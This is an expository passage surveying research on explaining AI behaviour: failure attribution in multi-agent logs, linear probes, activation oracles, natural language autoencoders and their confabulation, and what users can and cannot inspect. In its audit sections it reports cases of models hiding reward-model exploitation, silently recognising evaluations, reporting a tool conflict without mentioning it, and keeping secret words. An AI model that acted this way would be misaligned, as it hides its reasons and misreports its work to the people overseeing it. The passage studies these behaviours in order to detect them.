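A failure label doesn't identify the cause of a failure either. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations, and found repeated steps in 71% of the successful traces from Gemini-3-Flash and 59% of the failed ones. Some repetition may be part of exploring a problem. The failure modes also change when agents work for different people and keep their information private. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some MAST modes, such as a lost conversation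 history, require a shared process and don't arise in such teams, but the teams also fail in new ways that MAST doesn't cover.

### Finding the agent and the step

A complete log of what the agents wrote should let a reader work out where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do this, using failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, most of them generated automatically and one, Magentic-One, built by hand. The tasks were real-world questions that required tools such as a web browser.

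They define the culprit by imagining a repair. Let τ be a run and Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ^(i,t) be the same run after someone has corrected agent *i*'s action at step *t* and adjusted the later steps to fit. The error is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours studying the logs to apply this definition. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before discussing them.

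GPT-4o then tried to find the same errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. The table averages the results over both types of system, with and without access to the correct answer.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
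| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that "the best method" achieves 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% in identifying the step, but the two figures belong to different methods. The method that was best at identifying the agent did worse than chance at identifying the step, and the best result for steps was less than three points above chance. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero. The methods did better at finding patterns over many runs, and on Magentic-One all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as most often responsible.

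Later work has used newer models than GPT-4o. AgentRx, which uses GPT-5 by default, first converts the log into a standard format, then derives checkable rules from the tool descriptions, any written policy and the run so far. In the T-shirt case, the rule was that the reported number must match the tool's response. A model then looks for the cause of the failure using a list of the broken rules and the evidence for each, rather than from the log alone. Barke and colleagues report that this improved identification of the step that caused the failure by 75% on average over earlier work. This appears to be a relative gain, which would raise a success rate of 14% to about 25%.

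Other researchers have gone beyond reading the log. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on runs in which researchers planted faults or replayed steps with changes. The paper also notes that methods of this kind mostly ignore which agents communicate with each other. DoVer, as Dechtiar and colleagues describe it, edits a message or a plan and counts the failure as debugged only if the edit fixes it. This is the better test in principle, because it makes the repair that Zhang and colleagues' experts could only imagine.

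Better methods won't remove every disagreement, because a failure may reasonably be blamed on more than one error. Barke and colleagues dispute which error Zhang's dataset marks as decisive in one run. The coordinating agent recovered from the marked error by switching from a web agent to a file agent, and the run became unrecoverable only later, after an agent hallucinated a file path. Barke and colleagues blame the later error. But if correcting the earlier one would have made the switch unnecessary, the earlier error was decisive by Zhang's definition. The two groups are asking different questions, and an explanation of the failure should mention both errors.

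*MAESTRO* (2026) adds that faulty runs often finish without any error signal, and that language models acting as judges disagree about the detailed causes even when given identical inputs. A user may therefore get a confident explanation of a wrong answer, with no sign that the log needs checking.

### A tool for people who repair workflows

Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *XAGEN*, interviewed 12 practitioners at their company about how they debug multi-agent systems. One said that when something is wrong, the agents are "very good at just going through". Another described losing information in their team's own code, which processed each agent's output before passing it on. When a result was wrong, it was hard to tell whether the agent or the code had caused the error.

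XAGEN turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools that lights up as the run proceeds. When a task finishes, a language model judges whether the output meets the stated goal (yes, no or unsure) and gives a reason. The flowchart displays each task's average score over past runs. Users can comment on an output, and the judge takes the comment into account next time. They can also change an agent's instructions and run the workflow again.

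Eight people from the same organisation examined one faulty workflow with XAGEN and another with raw logs and AgentOps, a commercial dashboard. They rated XAGEN higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction, and liked the flowchart most. Wang and colleagues call the study preliminary. Each session lasted only 20 minutes, and they didn't measure whether people found more errors or found them faster with XAGEN.

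The judge is also limited because its prompt contains the task, the expected output, any feedback and the agent's final answer, but not the messages that the agent received. It could detect that a supplier recommendation was badly written, but not that it left out an expired certificate, unless a person had already listed the certificate in the expected output.

### What poker agents say, believe and do

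To compare agents' reasons with their behaviour, researchers need a setting where they can check both. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used poker, where software can estimate the chance that a hand will win. Six language models played against each other and against five scripted players with fixed styles. Before each action, an agent wrote a short explanation. It also kept numerical scores for every opponent on traits such as aggressiveness, and received these scores as input for its next decision. Language models then audited each explanation against the action and the state of the game, alongside a rule-based check.

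Before any shared cards were on the table, the auditing models classed 31% of the explanations as rationalised, meaning they contained contradictions or implausible justifications, or left out relevant beliefs. After the first three shared cards, this rose to 61%, and it stayed near that level for the rest of the hand. The rule-based check found a smaller rise, from 15% to 27%, and its figure reached 39% by the last round.

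Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex, but the audits don't quite establish this. They test whether an explanation fits the odds and the action, not whether it describes what caused the action. If an agent makes a bad bet because it overrates its hand, and explains that it thought the hand was strong, the explanation is faithful, but an auditor may well call it implausible. The rule-based check also classed all 278 high-risk actions as rationalised, which suggests that its result depended on the bet and not on the explanation.

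Their evidence on beliefs is stronger because they intervened. They changed one trait in an opponent's profile, enough to move a rating of 0.5 to about 0.92 or 0.08, and kept the rest of the decision the same. The agents changed their action in 26% of cases when the trait was aggressiveness and 27% when it was risk tolerance. Nearly 90% of these changes were in the expected direction, so the profiles did influence play. The same method would work on messages between agents. A researcher could remove the certificate from the compliance worker's message, keep the rating, and see whether the recommendation changes.

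The profiles also suggest that a reason can change meaning between agents while its wording stays the same. The models soon agreed on which scripted players were more aggressive but disagreed about risk tolerance, although they had observed similar behaviour. If one agent passes the word "risky" to another built on a different model, the second may interpret it differently.

### Do explanations of the parts add up?

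Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that explaining each agent separately and then combining the explanations cannot work. Explanations of different components come in forms that nobody can compare directly, such as highlighted pixels for an image model and a list of actions for a tool. An error at one step may cause a failure only several steps later, so explaining each action doesn't show why the whole run failed. And when a system serves many users at once, a failure leaves thousands of partial explanations to sort through.

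They also argue against SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for a result among its inputs by averaging the difference each input makes across every possible combination of the others. This requires evaluating 2^n combinations for *n* inputs. If the inputs are agents that all depend on each other, most combinations are undefined or fail trivially, as when a planner has no writer to work with. SHAP can still be calculated when combinations fail, but the result is useless. If a system needs all three of its agents to succeed, each receives exactly a third of the credit, regardless of which one is weakest.

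Zhu and colleagues offer no experiment, but the work on failures allows a partial test of their claims. SHAP fails here because it removes components, which an investigator doesn't have to do. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the investigator corrects a component's action instead, and DoVer applies this idea. Incompatible forms are also less of a problem when the explanations come from logs. AgentRx compared a tool's response with an agent's claim by converting both into one format, though nobody has shown that this would work for highlighted pixels or activations.

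Dechtiar and colleagues provide the best counterexample on errors that carry forward over time. They recorded the inputs and rules behind each decision as well as its result, so they could trace a correct answer from where the system generated it to the rule that blocked it. In that case, explanations of the parts did together explain the system, because the records included the links between them. Explanations written from execution traces will have gaps wherever those links are missing. Zhu and colleagues are right that a set of separate explanations is not an explanation of the system, but their call for "entirely new frameworks" seems to go further than their argument supports.

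Their case is strongest when no component is at fault. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed. Suppose the supplier company had told its planner to keep summaries to one line, and its writer to use only what the critic had approved. By following their instructions, the two agents would together have removed the certificate from the recommendation. A search for the decisive error would find no wrong action to correct, because the fault would lie in how the company had divided the work.

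## How explanations are read from a model's activations

Activations are closer to the cause of a model's answer than any text the model writes about it, but a method that turns activations into a statement can add its own errors. A linear probe gives a probability for one property that the researcher chose in advance. A verbalizer writes whole paragraphs, so it can reveal something nobody thought to look for, but it can also make things up.

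### What a linear probe shows

To build a linear probe for whether a text is about a crime, a researcher records the model's activations on many texts, labels each text 1 or 0, and fits the weights that best separate the two groups. For an activation **h**, the probe then computes

$$p(\text{crime} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here **w** holds one weight for each number in the activation, b is a constant, and σ turns the score into a probability. If an activation had only two numbers, (2, −1), and fitting gave **w** = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability about 82%.

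Even if the probe is right about 95% of new texts, this shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. For example, the activations of a model that assesses loan applications probably encode the applicant's gender, because the first name is in the prompt. A probe could recover the gender even if the decision never depended on it. "The model considered the applicant's gender" would then be an unfaithful explanation, even though the probe was accurate.

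A probe can also achieve high accuracy by memorising which words go with which label. Researchers check for this with a control task, in which they give each word an arbitrary label, so that "bank" is always 1 and "river" always 0, and train the same kind of probe on those labels. The probe can get these labels right only by memorising them. If it scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control, memorisation could explain most of its success. A control score of 55% would be much stronger evidence that the activations represent the property.

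Whether the model uses the property is a separate question, and answering it takes an intervention. One option is to remove the part of the activation that lies along the probe's weights,

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

and let the model continue from **h**′. The probe now gives every text the same score. If the loan decision changes, the direction probably mattered, although any large edit can disturb a model, so a careful researcher also tries an edit of the same size in a random direction. If the decision stays the same, the model may have ignored the information or may hold a second copy of it elsewhere. The swap of Texas for California described earlier was an intervention of this general kind.

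Probes for truth or hallucination are also useful only if they work on statements unlike those in their training set. A probe trained on true and false claims about cities might learn how familiar a city's name is, and then fail on claims about drugs. Activations seem to contain information about errors. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues from the same year in which a linear model predicted from the activations whether an answer was correct, while the language model's written confidence was almost uninformative. That finding doesn't establish that the same linear model would catch errors on a new subject.

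Probes can perform poorly even when the test data differ only modestly from the training data. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, taught a model invented facts about 200 fictional people, trained probes on its activations for 160 of them and tested the probes on the same questions about the other 40. The probes identified attributes such as a person's favourite food or sport in only 18% to 38% of cases. Random guessing would be right at least 10% of the time, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

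### Oracles that answer questions about activations

A linear probe needs a new set of labels for every question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model to take activations as input and answer any question about them in words. They tested it on models that play the game Taboo, which give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The researcher runs the Taboo model on a prompt, records its activations, and gives the oracle a prompt with placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "What is the secret word?" At each placeholder, the system changes the oracle's own activation **h** to

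$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

where **v** is an activation from the Taboo model. The formula rescales **v** to the length of **h** before adding it, so that activations from any source arrive at a strength the oracle can handle.

The training set had about a million examples with known answers. In some, the oracle answered questions about a conversation's hidden instructions, such as an order to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text or predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations. None of the examples came from a model with a secret, but the oracle still named the Taboo word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. When a model followed encoded instructions that it did not disclose, the oracle scored 59%, against 52% for the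 best earlier method. On two of three tasks involving secrets, the oracle also did at least as well as the best method that used only text.

It still named the wrong word in nearly four out of five cases, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low. It could identify hallucinations from a single activation, but simply prompting a model also worked well.

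Oracles also have blind spots that depend on how their developers trained them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several by first having them reproduce the text before an activation and then fine-tuning them on questions. The oracles with the most training in reproducing text kept doing so when asked about hints in a chain of thought, instead of answering. Rewording a question could shift an oracle's scores by about 10%. Results also depend on which layer the activations come from. Torrielli and colleagues trained an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B that found the secret word 41% of the time from activations three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6% from those at the midpoint. An auditor who looked only at the midpoint could easily conclude that the model had no secret word.

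### Whose knowledge the answer contains

A verbalizer is itself a language model that has learned many facts about the world. If it outputs "dollar" when prompted about an activation from a sentence on the United States, it may have read the dollar from the activation, or it may have read only the country and added the currency from its own training.

Li and colleagues first checked whether the usual tests require activations. They asked six kinds of factual question and compared a trained verbalizer with the same base model given only the original text. With Llama 3.1 8B, both averaged 64%. With Ministral 8B, the verbalizer scored 61% and the text-only model scored 68%. A good score on these questions is therefore weak evidence of what the verbalizer extracts from the activations.

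To separate the two sources of knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people and asked a verbalizer without that training about the model's activations. When each person's country matched the associations of their name, the verbalizer identified it 72% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3% when they shuffled the attributes so that names no longer predicted them, and to zero when the attributes were made-up words. The fine-tuned model had learned the facts in each case, so the verbalizer's 72% accuracy seems to have come largely from stereotypes about names.

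In a more troubling reverse experiment, the researchers taught the made-up facts to the verbalizer and gave it activations from a model that had never seen them. A faithful verbalizer should never have given the made-up answers, but this one did in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. The lower rates may be little better than guessing among a few values, but even a lucky guess is a confabulation, because the made-up words could have come only from the verbalizer.

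Despite these results, verbalizers can evidently report some information from another model that they don't contain themselves. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled attributes and found that their broader training raised accuracy on open models from about 5% to 14%. Accuracy reached 35% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Taboo results are further evidence of this, since the secret words were not in the text. But a reader can't tell whether a given answer comes from the other model or from the verbalizer itself. Li and colleagues suggest testing verbalizers with questions that the two models answer differently.

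### How far to trust an oracle's confidence

An auditor could tolerate many wrong answers if each came with a reliable confidence score. A score is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of producing a confidence score, using 20 secret words and 6,000 samples for each of four oracles. The oracles were right on 17% to 65% of samples.

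Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. In one pair of samples where the secret word was "blue", the oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct and an incorrect answer. Sampling 20 answers and counting how often the most common one appeared worked much better, giving 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one. This was the best-calibrated method for free-text answers, and five secret words with known answers were enough to tune it.

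The method that best separated right answers from wrong ones was to have the oracle score each of the 20 candidate words and choose the most probable. This also made the oracle more accurate, sometimes more than twice as accurate as when it answered in free text, where generic words such as "secret" compete with the real answer. But the method requires a list of possible secrets, and the oracle will pick a word from the list even if the real secret is missing or the model has none. The experiment had no such cases, so it doesn't show whether the oracle's confidence would then be suitably low.

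### How a natural language autoencoder works

With an oracle, the auditor has to know what to ask. Anthropic's activation verbalizer, released in May 2026, needs no question. Together with its partner model, the reconstructor, it forms a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train as follows:

1. Record an activation **h** from the target model, usually about two thirds of the way through its layers, and scale it to length 1.
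2. Insert **h** into the prompt of the verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target model, in place of one token. The verbalizer writes a description z of four or five short passages.
3. Give z, and nothing else, to the reconstructor, a copy of the target model cut off at the layer that **h** came from. It produces an estimate **ĥ**(z).
4. Measure the error. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour descriptions that lead to small errors.

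The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}(z)\rVert^2$$

To make this number easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation **h̄**. The result is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2}$$

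If guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the autoencoder reduces it to 0.24, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. The trained autoencoders reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require descriptions to be true, or even to be in English. When the researchers started from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so they first trained both halves on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model reading a given text might be "thinking about". A penalty for drifting too far from this starting point also helps keep the text readable. The descriptions could still have become a private code between the two halves, but paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

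### Uses in audits, and steering by edited descriptions

The descriptions have helped find real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

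In another case, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method that traces influences between features supported this. In both cases, the descriptions provided a hypothesis that other evidence supported.

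A more systematic test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. For instance, it adds chocolate to recipes because it has learned that reward models give such recipes higher scores, and it conceals this reason. An AI agent investigated the model, and the agent passed if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such errors. Agents with an NLA sometimes passed without any access to the training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The NLA also helped agents that could search all of the training data, though they didn't find significantly more of the model's odd habits with it. Explanations from an NLA trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models.

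The verbalizer in this test began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held the relevant knowledge. Given the experiments with invented people, it may have supplied some of that knowledge from its weights rather than reading it from the activations. This matters to anyone who takes the description as evidence of what influenced a particular answer. It hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, because the copy learned it from the same training.

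Editing a description and observing the model provides better evidence about causes. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description already referred to a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes to the rest of the text, passed both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference Δ between the two results. They then added it to the model's activation at that point:

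$$\mathbf{h} \rightarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

When the strength of the edit, α, was high enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were garbled. The edit might also have made the word "mouse" more likely in general instead of changing a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced odd answers more often than a random edit did, although the change contained no numbers. The effect is fragile, since the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

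NLAs have also picked up signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the NLA's description of any of them referred to an evaluation. This happened in 4% of ordinary coding sessions (two sessions, both about designing evaluations). The rate exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 real evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never mentioned being tested. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model openly mentioned a test in more responses than the method flagged. The rates can help compare evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

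### Right theme, invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the descriptions and found that the text supported claims about themes more often than claims about details. For Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people and things, and 24% of claims about details. False claims were usually still related to the text. One description contained the false claim that a passage on Korean historical records mentioned a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*.

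The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and put little weight on single statements. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim also harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to identify individual false claims.

The Anthropic team found that the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat with further training, although it should fall if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) report a worse result in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They split the descriptions from Anthropic's four publicly released NLAs into separate claims and had a language model check each one against the source text.

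| Target model | Assertions unsupported or contradicted by the text | Share of the description they take up | Correct continuation chosen from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

For the last column, another judge saw only the description and had to pick out the text that came next. It nearly always succeeded, so the descriptions contain useful information as well as invented details. In one example, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was about someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis and, a few words later, Tracy Ellzell.

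To follow the change over time, Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models. As reconstruction improved, an index of confabulation and bad writing rose, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96. The index averages unsupported claims with writing defects, so the correlations don't measure confabulation alone, but unsupported claims also increased. Both measures also follow the same training run, so their correlation can't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. The models were much smaller than Anthropic's, which may partly explain why the two groups found different trends.

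The judge compared assertions with the source text, not with the model's computation, and skipped claims about hidden computation or about what would come next. The finding that more than 75% of assertions were unsupported therefore does not show that 75% of the explanations are unfaithful. An unsupported statement can still describe the model correctly. The user's being Russian was mentioned nowhere in the English prompt, so a description that called the user Russian would probably count as unsupported, yet it pointed to what had gone wrong in the model. A statement can also pass the check by repeating a fact from the text that played no part in the answer. The figures are still a reason for distrust, since a verbalizer that so often invents details about the text may well also invent claims that nobody can check.

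### False descriptions that reconstruct well

An experiment that Lek and colleagues cite shows that explanations can be almost entirely false and still support reconstruction. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's usual guesses and the other from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, 99.3% of the second NLA's statements were implausible, meaning untrue of the source text, yet its FVE was 0.68, almost the same as the first NLA's 0.70. Training also reduced the first NLA's share of plausible statements from 21% to 7.6%.

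A likely reason is that Claude's false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly. Reconstruction seems to depend mostly on the passage about that word, and an NLA trained on that passage alone reached 0.67. If so, the rest of the description can be nearly all wrong without making reconstruction much worse. Training did remove filler. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every starting description, it disappeared within 100 training steps. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual data, so larger NLAs may depend less on their starting descriptions.

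Lek and colleagues also show that the loss can fail to reward a true and informative description. In their example, an activation has only two numbers and is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). If it points right, the description "horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities.

The reconstructor must answer with a single vector **u** of length 1. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2**h**·**u**, so the smallest average loss is

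$$\min_{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{u}\rVert^2\mid z\right] = 2 - 2\,\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}(z)\rVert$$

where **μ**(z) is the average of the activations that fit the description. With no description, the four directions average to zero and the loss is 2. With "horizontal", right and left also average to zero, and the loss is still 2. The arithmetic is easy to check. If the reconstructor answers "right", the error is 0 when the activation points right and 4 when it points left, which averages 2. Without the description, the errors for up and down are 2 each, and the average of 0, 4, 2 and 2 is again 2. The verbalizer gains nothing by providing the information.

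### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues propose a fix, Flow-NLA, which gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. The noisy copy is a**h** + b**ε**, where **h** is the activation, **ε** is random noise, and a and b set how much of the signal survives. The reconstructor must remove the noise, and the description helps if it rules out possible activations that the noisy copy does not.

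Suppose the activation points right and its blurred copy, once rescaled, is (0.55, 0.5), with noise 0.6 times as strong as the signal. This point is almost as close to up as to right. Without a description, the probabilities are about 51% for right and 44% for up, so the best estimate lies between them, at (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of about 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, which raises the probability of right to about 96%, moves the estimate to (0.91, 0) and reduces the squared error to about 0.01. The total reward for the true description over many noise levels is about log 2, or one bit, as expected for a description that halves the number of possibilities.

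In full, the verbalizer's reward is

$$R(\mathbf{h},z) = -\frac{1}{2}\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}-\hat{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}}(\mathbf{x}_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert^2\,d\lambda$$

where λ is the logarithm of the ratio of signal to noise, **x**_λ is the blurred activation at that level, and **ε̂** is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise. The use of many levels matters because an almost clean copy gives the activation away whatever the description says, while a copy that is nearly all noise brings back the original problem.

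Compared with the usual training, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted assertions from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma-3-12B and from 81.3% to 72.8% for Apertus-v1.5-8B. The descriptions also had fewer writing defects and stayed about as useful for classifying the text and choosing its continuation. They were somewhat less useful for predicting whether Qwen and Apertus would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

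Most assertions still failed the check. Flow-NLA mainly prevented the increase in confabulation during reinforcement learning, and most of the confabulation present after the first stage of training remained. The four directions explain why the old loss can ignore true information, but they do not explain why a verbalizer would add false information. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may still favour unsupported wording if it helps predict the activation. They did not reward agreement with the source text directly because they worried that this would draw the descriptions away from what the activation alone reveals.

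### Recovering the text before answering

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes AVPO, a method that uses the source text for training. One model reconstructs the text from an activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions from that reconstruction. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the reconstruction already contained the error.

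After basic training, the first model writes eight candidate reconstructions for each activation, and the researchers score every candidate:

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

G and D measure how well the candidate supports answers about the source's gist and details, and A measures how well its names and numbers match the source's. The model then learns to prefer high-scoring candidates to low-scoring ones. AVPO scored up to 17.1 percentage points higher for gist and 9.3 for details than the strongest of five earlier methods. The comparison did not include NLAs. The language model that supplied the G and D rewards also graded the main test, which may favour AVPO.

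The effect on hallucination is clearest in a test with 250 one-sentence summaries of patients' notes. A different model did the grading where judgement was needed. The three earlier methods in the table answer questions directly from the activation.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Correct sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier verbalizers | 1–9% | 87–99% | 99–100% |
| AVPO before preference training | 0% | 6% | 96% |
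| AVPO after preference training | 3% | 10% | 70% |
| Answers with no information about the patient | 0% | 0% | 70% |

AVPO invents far fewer names, but it rarely gives the right one. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a conservative failure, in which missing details are left out rather than invented. This is an improvement for a doctor, who can notice a missing name more easily than a wrong one. The preference training did not cause this improvement, though, because the rate of invented names was already 6% before that training and rose afterwards. The training also reduced accuracy on the patient's sex to the level of an answer based on no information, and the reconstructions became more repetitive.

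AVPO is designed to recover the source text, which an auditor usually already has. Even a perfect reconstruction would show only that the activation preserved the text, not what the model inferred from it or how the model used it. If a model mistook an English-speaking user for a Russian, AVPO would not reward a description that revealed the mistake.

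## What users and auditors cannot see in the pipeline

Probes and verbalizers need a model's activations, which most people who rely on LLMs can't access. Often they can't see the system's instructions, search results or reasoning text either. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) consider an online shop's customer-service agent that looks up orders, issues refunds and passes some cases to human staff. They point out that customers get no reason when the agent passes their case to staff, and can't tell how far their history with the shop affected the response.

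### Withheld, unrecorded or unreadable

If this agent refuses a customer a refund, the shop may be withholding the reason. The reason could be in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Companies also withhold model weights, raw reasoning text and the rules by which a search tool ranks its results. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) write that major developers keep their training data secret for economic and proprietary reasons. They also describe software that may process a prompt before the model receives it, or filter the output afterwards. They call these steps grey zones because a given system may or may not include them. A user who gets an evasive answer can't tell whether the model wrote it or a filter substituted it for the model's answer.

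Sometimes nobody recorded the reason. The agent might have drafted an approval and discarded it, or replaced a detailed memory of the customer's past returns with the words "frequent returner". The shop might send simple requests to a cheaper model without logging which model answered. The company then has nothing to disclose. If asked about a draft it no longer has, the agent can only guess, and a wrong guess is a confabulation. Raza and colleagues want designers to decide before deployment what the system will log, since adding transparency later is costly and often leaves gaps.

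Some records may exist in a form that nobody can read. Activations are the obvious example, but a long execution trace can be nearly as hard to read. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) report that a trace and its accompanying instructions could exceed 250,000 tokens, too many for the language model they used under its free plan. Disclosing withheld material can still leave it unreadable. Even if a developer published its training data, the model's weights would contain no links back to the documents that shaped them, as Hohensinner and colleagues note.

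### Summaries in place of the raw chain of thought

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary written by a model. In 2025 Google began showing summaries of Gemini's thinking, and Anthropic did the same for its Claude 4 models, but DeepSeek displayed R1's full chain. Companies change these policies from one model to the next, and a company's app may show something different from its API.

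A summary raises two questions of faithfulness, because it may misrepresent the chain, and the chain may misrepresent the computation. A hint test on summaries mixes the two. Let *a* be the share of raw chains that mention the hint, and *k* the share of those mentions that the summary keeps. If the summary never invents a mention, then

$$\text{visible rate} = a \times k$$

If 60% of the chains mention the hint and the summaries keep 70% of those mentions, a user sees the hint in 42% of cases. She would see the same share if 42% of the chains mentioned it and the summaries kept every mention. Losing mentions in the summaries could be serious, because in the keyword counts described earlier, more than half of the hinted answers had hint-related words only in the thinking text.

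Measuring *k* requires comparing the summaries with the originals, and for a closed model only the laboratory has both. An outside researcher could summarise an open model's chains of thought and compare the summaries with the originals, but her result would apply to her own summariser, not the company's.

### Who can run which test

The table compares typical access to a closed model, one whose weights the laboratory keeps to itself.

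| | User of a chat product | Developer with programming access | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Usually hidden | The developer's own prompt, but perhaps not text that the provider adds | Full text |
| Chain of thought | Full text, a summary or nothing | Full text, a summary or nothing | Raw text |
| Retrieved passages | The pages that the answer cites | Everything, if the developer built the search | Everything its own search logs |
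| Execution trace | Progress messages | Whatever the developer's software logs | Whatever its own products log |
| Weights and activations | No | No | Yes |
| *Hint test* | A few questions by hand, on the visible text | Many questions, on the visible text | Many questions, on the raw text |
| *Editing the chain* | No | Only if the interface accepts an edited chain | Yes |
| *Removing or altering passages* | Only in text the user pastes in | Yes, if the developer built the search | Yes |
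| *Probing and altering activations* | No | No | Yes |

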